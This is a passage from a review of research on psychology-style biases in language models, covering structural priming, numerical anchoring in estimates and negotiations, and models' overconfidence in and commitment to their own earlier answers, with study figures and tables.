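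The prepositional form gained more in percentage points, while the double object gained more in proportion to its starting rate. For example, if one form rose from 20% to 30% of completions and another from 2% to 5%, the first would gain more points, but the second would more than double. The log-probability measure responds to ratios, so this result is compatible with the stronger double-object priming in earlier studies. An automatic classifier labelled the completions, and when checked against human labels, it missed between a quarter and nearly half of the completions in each of the two forms. Such errors are more likely to have made the differences look smaller than to have created them.

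Priming was stronger when the target continued the prime's story, as when "gave a toy to a man" came before "The man sent the". Because these pairs also repeat a noun, the stronger priming could come from the coherent story, the repeated word, or both. Completions that kept the prime's sentence form also repeated more of its words and were closer to it in meaning. On semantic priming alone, Pucci and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that overlap in meaning predicted the activation of related words better in GPT-3 than in people.

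In a dialogue, a model's reply can be compared with what a person wrote at the same point. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) used 707 everyday English dialogues in which 16 Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, had replaced one speaker. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun", and Eberstadt counted how many rules from the previous turn reappeared in the reply. Every model reused more rules from the turn it was answering than from an unrelated turn, and the difference was larger for rarer rules. This difference can't be attributed to priming alone, because a reply on the same topic may need similar sentences anyway.

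The instruction-tuned models also reused more rules than the people they had replaced, with odds about 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. Their replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap with any text, including unrelated turns. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the tuned models no longer exceeded people, and their odds of reusing a rule were about 40% lower than those of their untuned counterparts. The higher raw odds therefore don't show that chat training makes models imitate their users' grammar.

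Newer studies have extended research on structural priming from scored sentences to free text and dialogue, and from models with a few hundred million weights to models with 70 billion. They have not tested the leading commercial models of 2026 or what happens when a model reasons before it answers.

### Distance instead of time

In people, priming depends on how much time passes and what happens in the meantime. Structural priming can last through ten intervening sentences, but the extra priming from a repeated verb fades after a few. Because reading ten sentences takes time, researchers who study people need extra effort to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the sentences themselves.

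*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that priming methods do not carry over naturally to language models, because the models have no concept of time. Researchers instead place the prime before the target in the same text. An hour's wait between two messages makes no difference to the model's probabilities unless the software has added a timestamp. The amount of text between prime and target, their positions, and other text that favours a different response can all change the effect.

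Sinclair and colleagues measured how distance affects priming in GPT-2 Large. They placed the prime at different points in a block of four sentences and filled the other places with short sentences such as "you might come". Priming weakened as the prime moved away from the target. With three fillers between prime and target, the effect for the gift forms dropped drastically, while the effect for actives and passives was still fairly strong. The non-matching prime always stood directly before the target, without fillers, so the change across positions is more informative than the size of the effect at any one position.

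This result resembles forgetting, but the prime was still in the context word for word. The additional text may have reduced the share of attention that went to the prime, and training may also have led the model to favour nearby sentences. The fillers contained neither gift form, so they offered little direct competition. Sentences in the opposite form might have weakened the effect faster. Priming grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five.

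The lexical boost fades quickly in people. The distance experiment did not test whether it also does so in language models, because it used only pairs without shared words. If the boost comes from looking up repeated words in the context, it might last much longer in a model than in a person.

### Residual activation and implicit learning

Psychologists have two main explanations of structural priming. In the residual activation account, processing a sentence leaves its structure active for a while, which makes the structure easier to use again. In the implicit learning account, people constantly predict what comes next and adjust their knowledge of the language when they are wrong, and larger errors cause larger adjustments.

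Residual activation explains the short-lived lexical boost well, but it does not easily explain priming that lasts across ten sentences. Implicit learning explains this persistence and the inverse frequency effect. It also fits the finding that people with amnesia show structural priming despite impaired memory for the prime sentences. Many psychologists combine the two accounts.

A model that only reads a prime cannot learn in the second sense, because its weights stay fixed, but it could still behave as if it were correcting an error. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested this with 22 verbs and models from the smallest GPT-2 to a 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3. They first trained models on a single prime, a procedure that changes the weights more after a less expected sentence. Then they left the weights unchanged and put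 the prime before the target. Models showed the inverse frequency effect in this setting too, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that, at least in this case, in-context learning is error-driven.

Other processes could produce the same pattern. Jumelet and colleagues point out that inverse frequency effects occur in human writing, so a model could have learned the pattern from its training text. Bayes' rule also predicts it. Suppose one group of writers uses the double-object form more than another. With a verb that usually takes the prepositional form, the first group might use the double object 30% of the time and the second 10%, so one double-object sentence triples the odds that the writer belongs to the first group. With a verb that usually takes the double object, the rates might be 90% and 70%, and the same observation multiplies the odds by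 only 1.3. A double object is stronger evidence about the writer when the verb rarely takes it, so a rational reader should more strongly expect another double object afterward.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found that priming can occur without the error-driven part. They gave Llama models several sentences in one form, recorded the internal values at the verb of the last one, and averaged them over many examples. Adding this average to a run with no prime produced priming. In Llama-2-13B, averages from layer 15 of 40 onwards shifted all 22 verbs towards the intended form. However, averages from verbs that already favoured the prepositional form produced a larger shift towards it, which is the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. The recorded values did contain information about how unexpected the prime was, but it did not drive the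 priming.

The clearest test uses sentences that first suggest one structure but have another. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers take the deer to be what the man hunted, until "ran" rules this out. Residual activation predicts that the abandoned reading will still prime later sentences. Error-driven learning predicts a shift towards the correct reading, and a larger shift the more surprising "ran" was.

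Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 open models with up to 70 billion weights and found both effects. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat the noun in a new fragment ("While the nurse washed the baby") as the verb's object. The effect averaged 0.72 in log-odds, roughly doubling the odds, and was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object. Ding controlled for the missing comma and the choice of verb. The shift towards the correct reading appeared mainly in how unexpected the corresponding word was in a later sentence of the same kind. In most models, a more surprising "ran" made that later word less unexpected.

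Activation patching located the two effects in different parts of the sentence. The model computes its internal values for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and does not change them afterwards. Ding replaced those values with values from a version with a comma, which makes the deer clearly the subject. On average, 37% of the object effect remained across the nine models tested, and almost none remained in the two largest. Replacing the values for "ran into the woods" left the object effect intact. Ding attributes the shift towards the correct reading to these later values.

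Residual activation thus describes the first effect well, except that the model's stored values do not fade, whereas fading defines residual activation in people. Error-driven learning describes the second, except that the adjustment lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, whereas the human process is defined by a lasting change in knowledge.

Ding could not reuse the human experiment unchanged. In the original study, people completed fragments aloud and used an object in 33.6% of completions after the misleading sentence, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma. Llama-3.1-70B instead used an object less often after the misleading sentence, by 17.6 percentage points. The misleading sentences lack a comma that writers normally include, and after reading one, models often left out the comma too, which made their own sentences misleading. This could not happen in the human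 study because people answered aloud. When Ding removed the models' misleading completions, all 12 models tested this way showed the human pattern.

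## Anchoring: numbers that pull later estimates

In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

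These medians, which *Anchors in the Machine* uses as its human benchmark, are enough to calculate an anchoring index:

index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference to the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. A negative index means the higher anchor led to lower estimates.

Psychologists have reproduced this two-step effect many times. The first Many Labs project tested anchoring with four questions, and all four showed a stronger effect than the original study had. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, calls anchoring one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human decisions and puts the typical anchoring index at 0.3 to 0.6.

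The number on the wheel was random, but the first question made people consider it as a possible answer. The evidence for anchoring is weaker when people never compare the number with the answer. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that exposure to an unrelated number could shift a later estimate. Later results were mixed, and the title of a 2002 paper describes the effect as "fragile".

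Psychologists have two main explanations of anchoring. In the insufficient adjustment account, people start from the anchor and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 20% to 50% plausible will stop near 20% when starting from 10%, and near 50% when starting from 65%. In the selective accessibility account, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997, the comparison itself causes anchoring. To judge whether the figure is above 65%, people think of reasons it might be that high, such as how many countries Africa has. Those reasons are still easy to recall when they make their own estimate.

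If people anchor because they stop adjusting too early, more effort should reduce anchoring. But *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that incentives and warnings do not reliably reduce it. This evidence does not count against selective accessibility, which also suggests why irrelevant numbers have a weaker effect. The number of socks in a drawer, for example, brings few facts about the Amazon rainforest to mind.

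### The SynAnchors measurements

Huang, Bie and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied the plank problem) built SynAnchors, a set of questions for measuring both kinds of anchoring in models. It has 60 two-step questions and 40 questions that follow an irrelevant number. DeepSeek-R1, also one of the models they tested, drafted candidate questions. Human annotators kept those that had a checkable or generally acceptable answer and that models were unlikely to have memorised.

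One two-step question is how much water the world's avocado farms use in a year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. Each model answered each question 100 times after the low anchor and 100 times after the high one, except Qwen3, which gave only 30 samples per question because of the cost. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest 15% of answers. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly (p < 0.05) and the index was above 0.4. For the avocado question, where the anchors are 7.2 billion apart, the medians would have to differ by more than 2.88 billion. This criterion is strict enough that the wheel experiment, with its index of 0.36, would not have met it.

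Each of the other 40 questions, such as how many billion trees the Amazon rainforest has, came after a line such as "The number of socks in your drawer: 939". The researchers compared answers with and without this line. They counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Average index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
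|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has an overall anchoring rate of about 60%, almost three times the strongest model's 22%, but its rate comes almost entirely from questions with irrelevant numbers. It often failed to give a usable answer, and the researchers left out questions with too few usable answers. Its three percentages are consistent only with 22 anchored questions out of 36 in the irrelevant-number set and one out of two in the two-step set. The larger models differ from the small ones mainly in that irrelevant numbers anchor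 them less often. On two-step questions, even the reasoning models were anchored about a third of the time.

Six of the 11 models had an average index of at least 0.4, the lower end of the human range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Huang and colleagues cite. GPT-4o and both reasoning models were below that range, but only DeepSeek-R1 was below Vaccaro's wider range. The comparison makes models look somewhat more anchored than they are because the researchers averaged the indices' absolute values. Estimates that went down after the high anchor could thus count towards the average as if the model had been anchored.

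The measure for irrelevant numbers has the same weakness. If a model's estimate for the Amazon falls from 390 to 300 billion trees after it reads about 939 socks, the estimate has moved away from 939, but the 23% change is still large enough to count. Random variation between samples also raises the average difference, because differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. The significance test should exclude many such cases, but it can't show whether the number caused the change, because the researchers didn't try a similar line without a number.

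### Other set-ups and other scales

Vaccaro shows that measured anchoring depends strongly on the details of the experiment. She combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with five questions, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend. Their anchoring indices ranged from clearly negative to above 1. A researcher could therefore select versions that show human-like anchoring in all three model families, or versions that show none. Vaccaro uses this to illustrate why researchers should fix such choices in advance, and makes no claim about how strongly anchors affect the models.

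Reading a model's answer probabilities directly removes the variation that comes from sampling answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo did this for six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. For each prompt, he calculated the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by probability. He used the African question only as a check, because the models might have learned the famous result. The main test used other questions about United Nations membership, such as the share of Asian countries. Five versions kept the anchors 10 and 65, and another five used new pairs that were also 55 apart.

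Most estimates rose with the higher anchor. With the original pair of anchors, the typical difference was 7.17 percentage points, or an anchoring index of 0.13. This is about a third of the human figure, but the comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a single question. Some individual models and questions showed much larger shifts.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities. He divided each prompt into four parts, ran all 16 combinations and calculated the average effect of adding the anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the estimate but had a smaller average contribution than the low anchor. Both can be true because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, and an anchor can make high answers more likely relative to low ones while making percentages in general less likely.

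### Newer models and longer reasoning

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on management decisions. The models chose an option on a numbered scale, with or without an anchor in the description. Anchoring was the only one of six biases that went in the same direction as in humans in all seven models. On average, the anchor moved the choice by 16% of the scale's length, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Individual models averaged between 11% and 20%. These figures come from only five anchoring scenarios.

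Kraishan mainly tested whether reasoning reduces bias, as it should if models resemble people who stop adjusting too early. The low scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on SynAnchors seem to show that it does, but those models also differ from the others in size and training. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the weights stayed the same. Anchoring did not reliably fall as the models reasoned more, but they reasoned only briefly. Claude never averaged more than 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 whatever limit Kraishan requested. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason for many thousands of tokens.

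*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports anchoring in models as recent as GPT-5.6, but uses the word for the effect of the order in which models find and read evidence. The experiment varied whether a document supporting the right answer or one supporting a wrong answer came first in a list of search results. GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the wrong answer 45.5 percentage points more often when the misleading document came first. When the models received all the evidence in full without having to search, the effect was undetectable in nine of the ten models. The experiment has no numerical anchor, and therefore no anchoring index, so it can't be used to update the findings on numbers.

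### Confidence and anchoring

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked whether one can predict when a model will resist an irrelevant number. They took 50 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one, such as "The slot machine stopped on 79" before a question about how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They calculated the probability of each of nine candidate answers, from 64 to 79 for this question, instead of having the models write an answer. They did this with a low anchor, a high anchor and no anchor.

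They measured confidence as the probability of the model's most probable candidate when there was no anchor. They measured the size of the effect as the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moved from some candidates to others. If an anchor moves 10 percentage points of probability from the candidate 72 to the candidate 79, the distance is 0.10.

Across six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the anchor shifted estimates less when confidence was higher, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation of confidence. At a given level of confidence, whether the model was right made no detectable difference to the shift.

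Part of the relationship between confidence and anchoring follows from how probabilities work. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of one candidate. If the model is unsure and gives that candidate a probability of 10%, the probability rises to 25%. If the model is almost certain of another answer and gives the candidate only 1%, the probability rises to about 3%. The odds triple in both cases, but the probability rises by about eight times as many percentage points when the model is unsure. Testing whether confidence also reduces anchoring in some other way requires comparing the changes in odds.

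The effect of training after pretraining is harder to interpret. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When Owusu and Feldman combined the two families, they found a strong relationship between confidence and anchoring in the instruction-tuned and distilled models, but no clear one in the base models. They concluded that later training strengthens the relationship, though their results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows how the distance changed with each standard deviation of confidence.

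| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning made the relationship much stronger in Qwen and left it almost unchanged in Llama. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that the combined result for base models was weak partly because the two models' confidence scales did not match. The distilled Qwen model is a poor comparison for the base model because it was built on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

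High anchors usually moved more probability than low ones. In base models, at least 92% of shifts went towards the anchor. In instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% of shifts went towards a high anchor, but only 50% to 64% went towards a low one. Low anchors therefore changed the tuned models' answers without reliably lowering them, which is not anchoring in the usual sense.

The link between anchoring and confidence resembles one found in people. Owusu and Feldman cite a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman in which anchoring was stronger when people were less confident. But Owusu and Feldman did not test people themselves, and their measure of confidence, the probability of a model's favourite answer, is not the same as a person's rating of how sure they feel. The similarity also does little to show what causes anchoring. Uncertain people might stop adjusting sooner because a wider range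 of values seems plausible to them, or they might have fewer facts to weigh against those the anchor brings to mind.

### Tracing an anchor inside a model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to look for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose six two-step and four irrelevant-number questions on which their test had already found anchoring, and ran each one in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processed the prompt normally while the researchers recorded its internal values.
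2. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the important words, including the anchor and the subject of the question.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean values for one word in one layer.

If restoring a value brings the model's prediction much closer to the clean one, that value matters. In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers but hardly at all after the middle of the network. The subject of the question mattered at least as much. The model's own first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect, so there was little sign that the model was following through on its earlier judgement.

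Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, but later layers could still determine how far the anchor moves the estimate, because a value at the anchor's position stops mattering once attention has copied its information to later positions. The experiment also did not compare a high anchor with a low one, so it shows where the words of the prompt affect the answer, which may not be where the answer moves towards the anchor. It tested only one model on ten questions, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

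*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Feldman, isolates the anchor more carefully. The researchers turned 100 questions into multiple-choice items with nine options, including the right answer and both anchors. Before each question, a slot machine again stopped on a number. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens, so the rest of the sentence could not explain a difference. The anchor reduced all four models' preference for the correct option over the anchor option.

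The average answer moved towards the anchor in all of them too, but by very different amounts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors moved it down by 14% of the range of options and high anchors moved it up by 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it moved down by 6% and up by 2%. Because the options ran from the low anchor to the high one, adding the two shifts gives an approximate anchoring index of 0.34 for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama. The low anchor had the larger effect in this Llama model, so high anchors don't always have the stronger pull either.

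The researchers then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in preference. To check the estimates, they kept the highest-ranked connections at their values from the control run and gave all the others their values from the anchored run. If a small set of connections restores most of the original preference, that set accounts for most of the anchor's effect. Sets of connections restored the preference much better than sets of whole components, such as attention heads, so anchoring in these models depends more on how information passes between components than on a few biased components.

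In Llama, the important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, which agrees with the activation patching result. In Qwen, they were in the middle and later layers. Within each model, high and low anchors worked through largely the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections chosen for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

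Base and instruction-tuned models also shared about 65% of their top connections, but here the two sets did not work equally well. For low anchors, the top 5% of the base Qwen model's own connections restored 92% of the effect in that model, while the same number chosen from the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most but left the pathways at about the same depth.

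Different models therefore probably don't share one set of components that produces anchoring. Researchers who find the pathways for high anchors in one model can expect them to work for low anchors in that model, but would have to search again in another model family or after further training. Different connections could still carry out the same calculation in each model. Irrelevant numbers and two-step questions might also use different pathways, and Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman traced only those for irrelevant numbers.

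None of this favours either human explanation. To test selective accessibility in a model, researchers would have to check whether a high anchor makes facts that suggest a high answer easier to retrieve, and whether those facts then raise the estimate. To test insufficient adjustment, they would have to look for an internal estimate that starts at the anchor and moves away from it through the layers or the written reasoning. Neither tracing study looked for either pattern.

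### Opening offers in negotiations

In a price negotiation, one side can choose the anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models, one selling and one buying, bargain over 161 items from an online marketplace. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. This led to significantly higher final prices with GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

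In one example with GPT-4o, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450. The opening price rose by $200, but the final price rose by $300. If the higher opening price only pulled up the buyer's estimate, the final price would not normally rise by more than the opening price did. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder, and the experiment does not separate this from the buyer's response to the opening price.

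Paying more did not always lower the buyers' reported satisfaction. In 32 of the 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations that the researchers read closely, the buyer reported greater satisfaction in the anchored version. The researchers suggest that a large discount from a high opening price looked like a success to the buyer, as it can to people.

Reasoning helped one buyer model resist the anchor. The researchers gave a buyer 1 for getting its target price and 0 for paying its assumed maximum. The seller's high opening price lowered the score of Qwen2.5 by 0.41, but lowered that of QwQ, a reasoning model developed from it, by only 0.26. The drop was about the same for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (0.40) as for GPT-4o (0.38), and o1 did better only when the researchers warned the buyer about the tactic. As in the comparison between SynAnchors and Kraishan's study, the effect of reasoning depends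 on the models and the task.

An opening offer can also carry information, unlike a number from a slot machine. A seller who opens high may be unwilling to accept a low price, so a buyer who raises its offer in response could be drawing a sensible conclusion. This can look like anchoring. For example, in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, negotiate how much a buyer would order and what it would pay. When the buyer made the first offer, the opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.91.

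Much of this correlation came from the buyers' circumstances. Buyers facing high demand both asked for more at the start and ended up with more than buyers facing low demand. Within the two groups, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.31. For payments they remained stronger, at 0.69 and 0.63. Even these figures combine different models and different levels of patience, which could affect both the first offer and the final deal. To measure the effect of the opening number itself, an experimenter would have to assign it at random and keep everything else about the negotiators the same.

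## Commitment: sticking to an answer already given

An anchor usually comes from someone else, but people's own earlier answers also influence their later ones. At least three effects can produce this commitment to an earlier answer or choice. Suppose someone has chosen one of two flats. Pressure to appear consistent may lead them to defend the choice to friends, because changing their mind would look bad. Choice-supportive bias may make them more confident that the flat is the better one simply because they chose it. Confirmation bias may lead them to take a good report about the flat more seriously than an equally reliable bad one.

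Any of these could stop someone from switching flats, but they depend on different conditions. Pressure to appear consistent should weaken when nobody else will know about the decision. Choice-supportive bias can occur without an audience or new information. Confirmation bias appears only when new information arrives, and researchers detect it by comparing how people treat supporting and opposing evidence of equal strength.

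Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, describe an experiment in which people watched a field of moving dots, made a two-way judgement about its direction, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the option they had chosen. This may be because committing to a choice saves people the effort of keeping track of every possibility, or because it spares them regret.

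Choice-supportive bias also affects memory. People tend to remember good features as belonging to the option they chose and bad features as belonging to the one they rejected. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, gave a version of this memory test to 17 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Each model chose one option from each of five pairs, then matched features to options. Most models were more likely to credit a good feature to the option they had chosen. Unlike people, GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. The feature lists were still in the context, so the test partly measures how well a model looks things up.

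### Showing or hiding the first answer

Because researchers can remove a model's first answer from its context, they can compare how it responds with and without that answer. Kumaran and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. The model answered a two-way question about latitude, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two options, which they rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.
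2. A second prompt repeated the question and contained either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place.
3. The same prompt gave advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or consisted only of "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.
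4. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers again measured its confidence in the option it had chosen first.

This makes 36 versions of the second prompt. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, answered 2,000 questions in each version. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the prompt showed its first answer and in 32.5% when the first answer was hidden. The researchers also tested a larger Gemma and two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview. The OpenAI models got harder questions, with the two options closer together, so that all four models were right about 76% to 82% of the time.

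| Model | Changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, first answer visible | Drop in changes across all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

The trials without advice best isolate the effect of the first answer, because they differ only in whether that answer is visible. Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer when it was visible, but did so roughly 12% of the time when it was hidden, judging by the averages for the other conditions. These changes came from random sampling and small differences in wording, so showing the first answer made the model more stable.

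Some of that stability is useful, since a user gains nothing from an answer that flips at random. The rise in confidence is harder to defend. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence was almost exactly right by Bayes' rule when it had neither its answer nor any advice, but 0.21 too high when it had only its answer. This is a simple case of choice-supportive bias, because the answer contained no new information about latitude.

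### The weight of opposing advice

Kumaran and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the advice should have changed the model's confidence. Let c be its confidence in its first answer and a the stated accuracy of advice that disagrees. If the first answer is right, the adviser is wrong, which has probability 1 − a. The confidence that should remain is:

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

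For a model with confidence 0.75 and opposing advice that is 70% accurate, this gives:

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56

The model should become much less sure but keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, however, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule. In this example, a drop that much larger would take the confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, and the model would switch answers.

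The average ratio was 2.44 for GPT-4o and 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B. These averages can be misleading because a trial that calls for only a tiny change can produce a very large ratio. The confidence levels at which Gemma 3 12B switched answers are easier to interpret. On a two-way question, Bayes' rule favours switching whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. The model switched at much higher confidence when its first answer was hidden than when it was visible.

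| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Bayes' rule favours switching below a confidence of | Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The mistake is clearest in the 50% row. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip, and the prompt described 50% as random chance. Yet the model usually gave up its answer when its confidence was 0.70, for example.

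Supporting advice had almost the right effect on Gemma 3 12B, raising its confidence on average by about 1.1 times as much as it should have. If the adviser in the earlier example agrees, for instance, confidence should rise from 0.75 to 0.875. Confirmation bias predicts the opposite pattern, with supporting advice counting for too much and opposing advice for too little. The result applies mainly to trials in which the first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence was usually already above 0.9, which left supporting advice little room to raise it, so the experiment could not test whether seeing its own answer makes a model favour agreement.

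### Copying, context and authorship

A model might keep its first answer by copying it without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place, so it did more than copy. But it still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, and copying may play a larger part in harder questions, where the model has less knowledge to correct the answer it sees.

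A general preference for text in the context over knowledge stored in the weights does not explain the effect. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, similar to the earlier results.

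The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma 3 12B then changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which was not a statistically significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own and comes from a drive for self-consistency.

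The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Even for the first part, the control changed more than the author's name. The new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, and included an invitation to change "the original answer of LLM 1" instead of the model's own. A cleaner control would describe the model's own accuracy as unknown too.

### Answers labelled as the model's own

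In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, the model had itself given the answer it was shown. Other researchers have labelled answers as the model's own whether or not it would have given them. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, placed each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

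Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's message. The researchers call this ownership bias. The average gap was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The gap varied widely between models; with the phrases, for example, it was 46 points for the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 and 2.5 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points by the same three methods.

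Only one of the four options for each question was correct, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so in the second. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, because in at least one method the researchers asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

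The gap also appeared on school mathematics problems with no listed options, where it averaged between 10 and 20 points. The models' confidence was again less accurate with the assistant label.

The word "you" can have a similar effect when a model evaluates a choice. In another of Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, a model chose between two candidates in one call and explained in a separate call what three neutral traits suggested about each. GPT-4o scored the explanations from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). When the prompt described a candidate only as having been chosen, the explanations scored 2.3 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. When the prompt added "by you", the scores were 3.5 and −2.3. Adding those words widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points, so about two thirds of the larger gap was present without them. A model could reasonably infer that a chosen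 candidate was better, but the choice is little evidence of what a neutral trait means.

When 284 people, most of them students or graduates of highly ranked universities, did the same evaluation task, the scores were 2.1 for the chosen option and −2.2 for the rejected one. Many of the 19 models in the main comparison had a smaller gap between the two scores. GPT-4o scored both the people's and the models' explanations, so the comparison depends on it reading both equally well.

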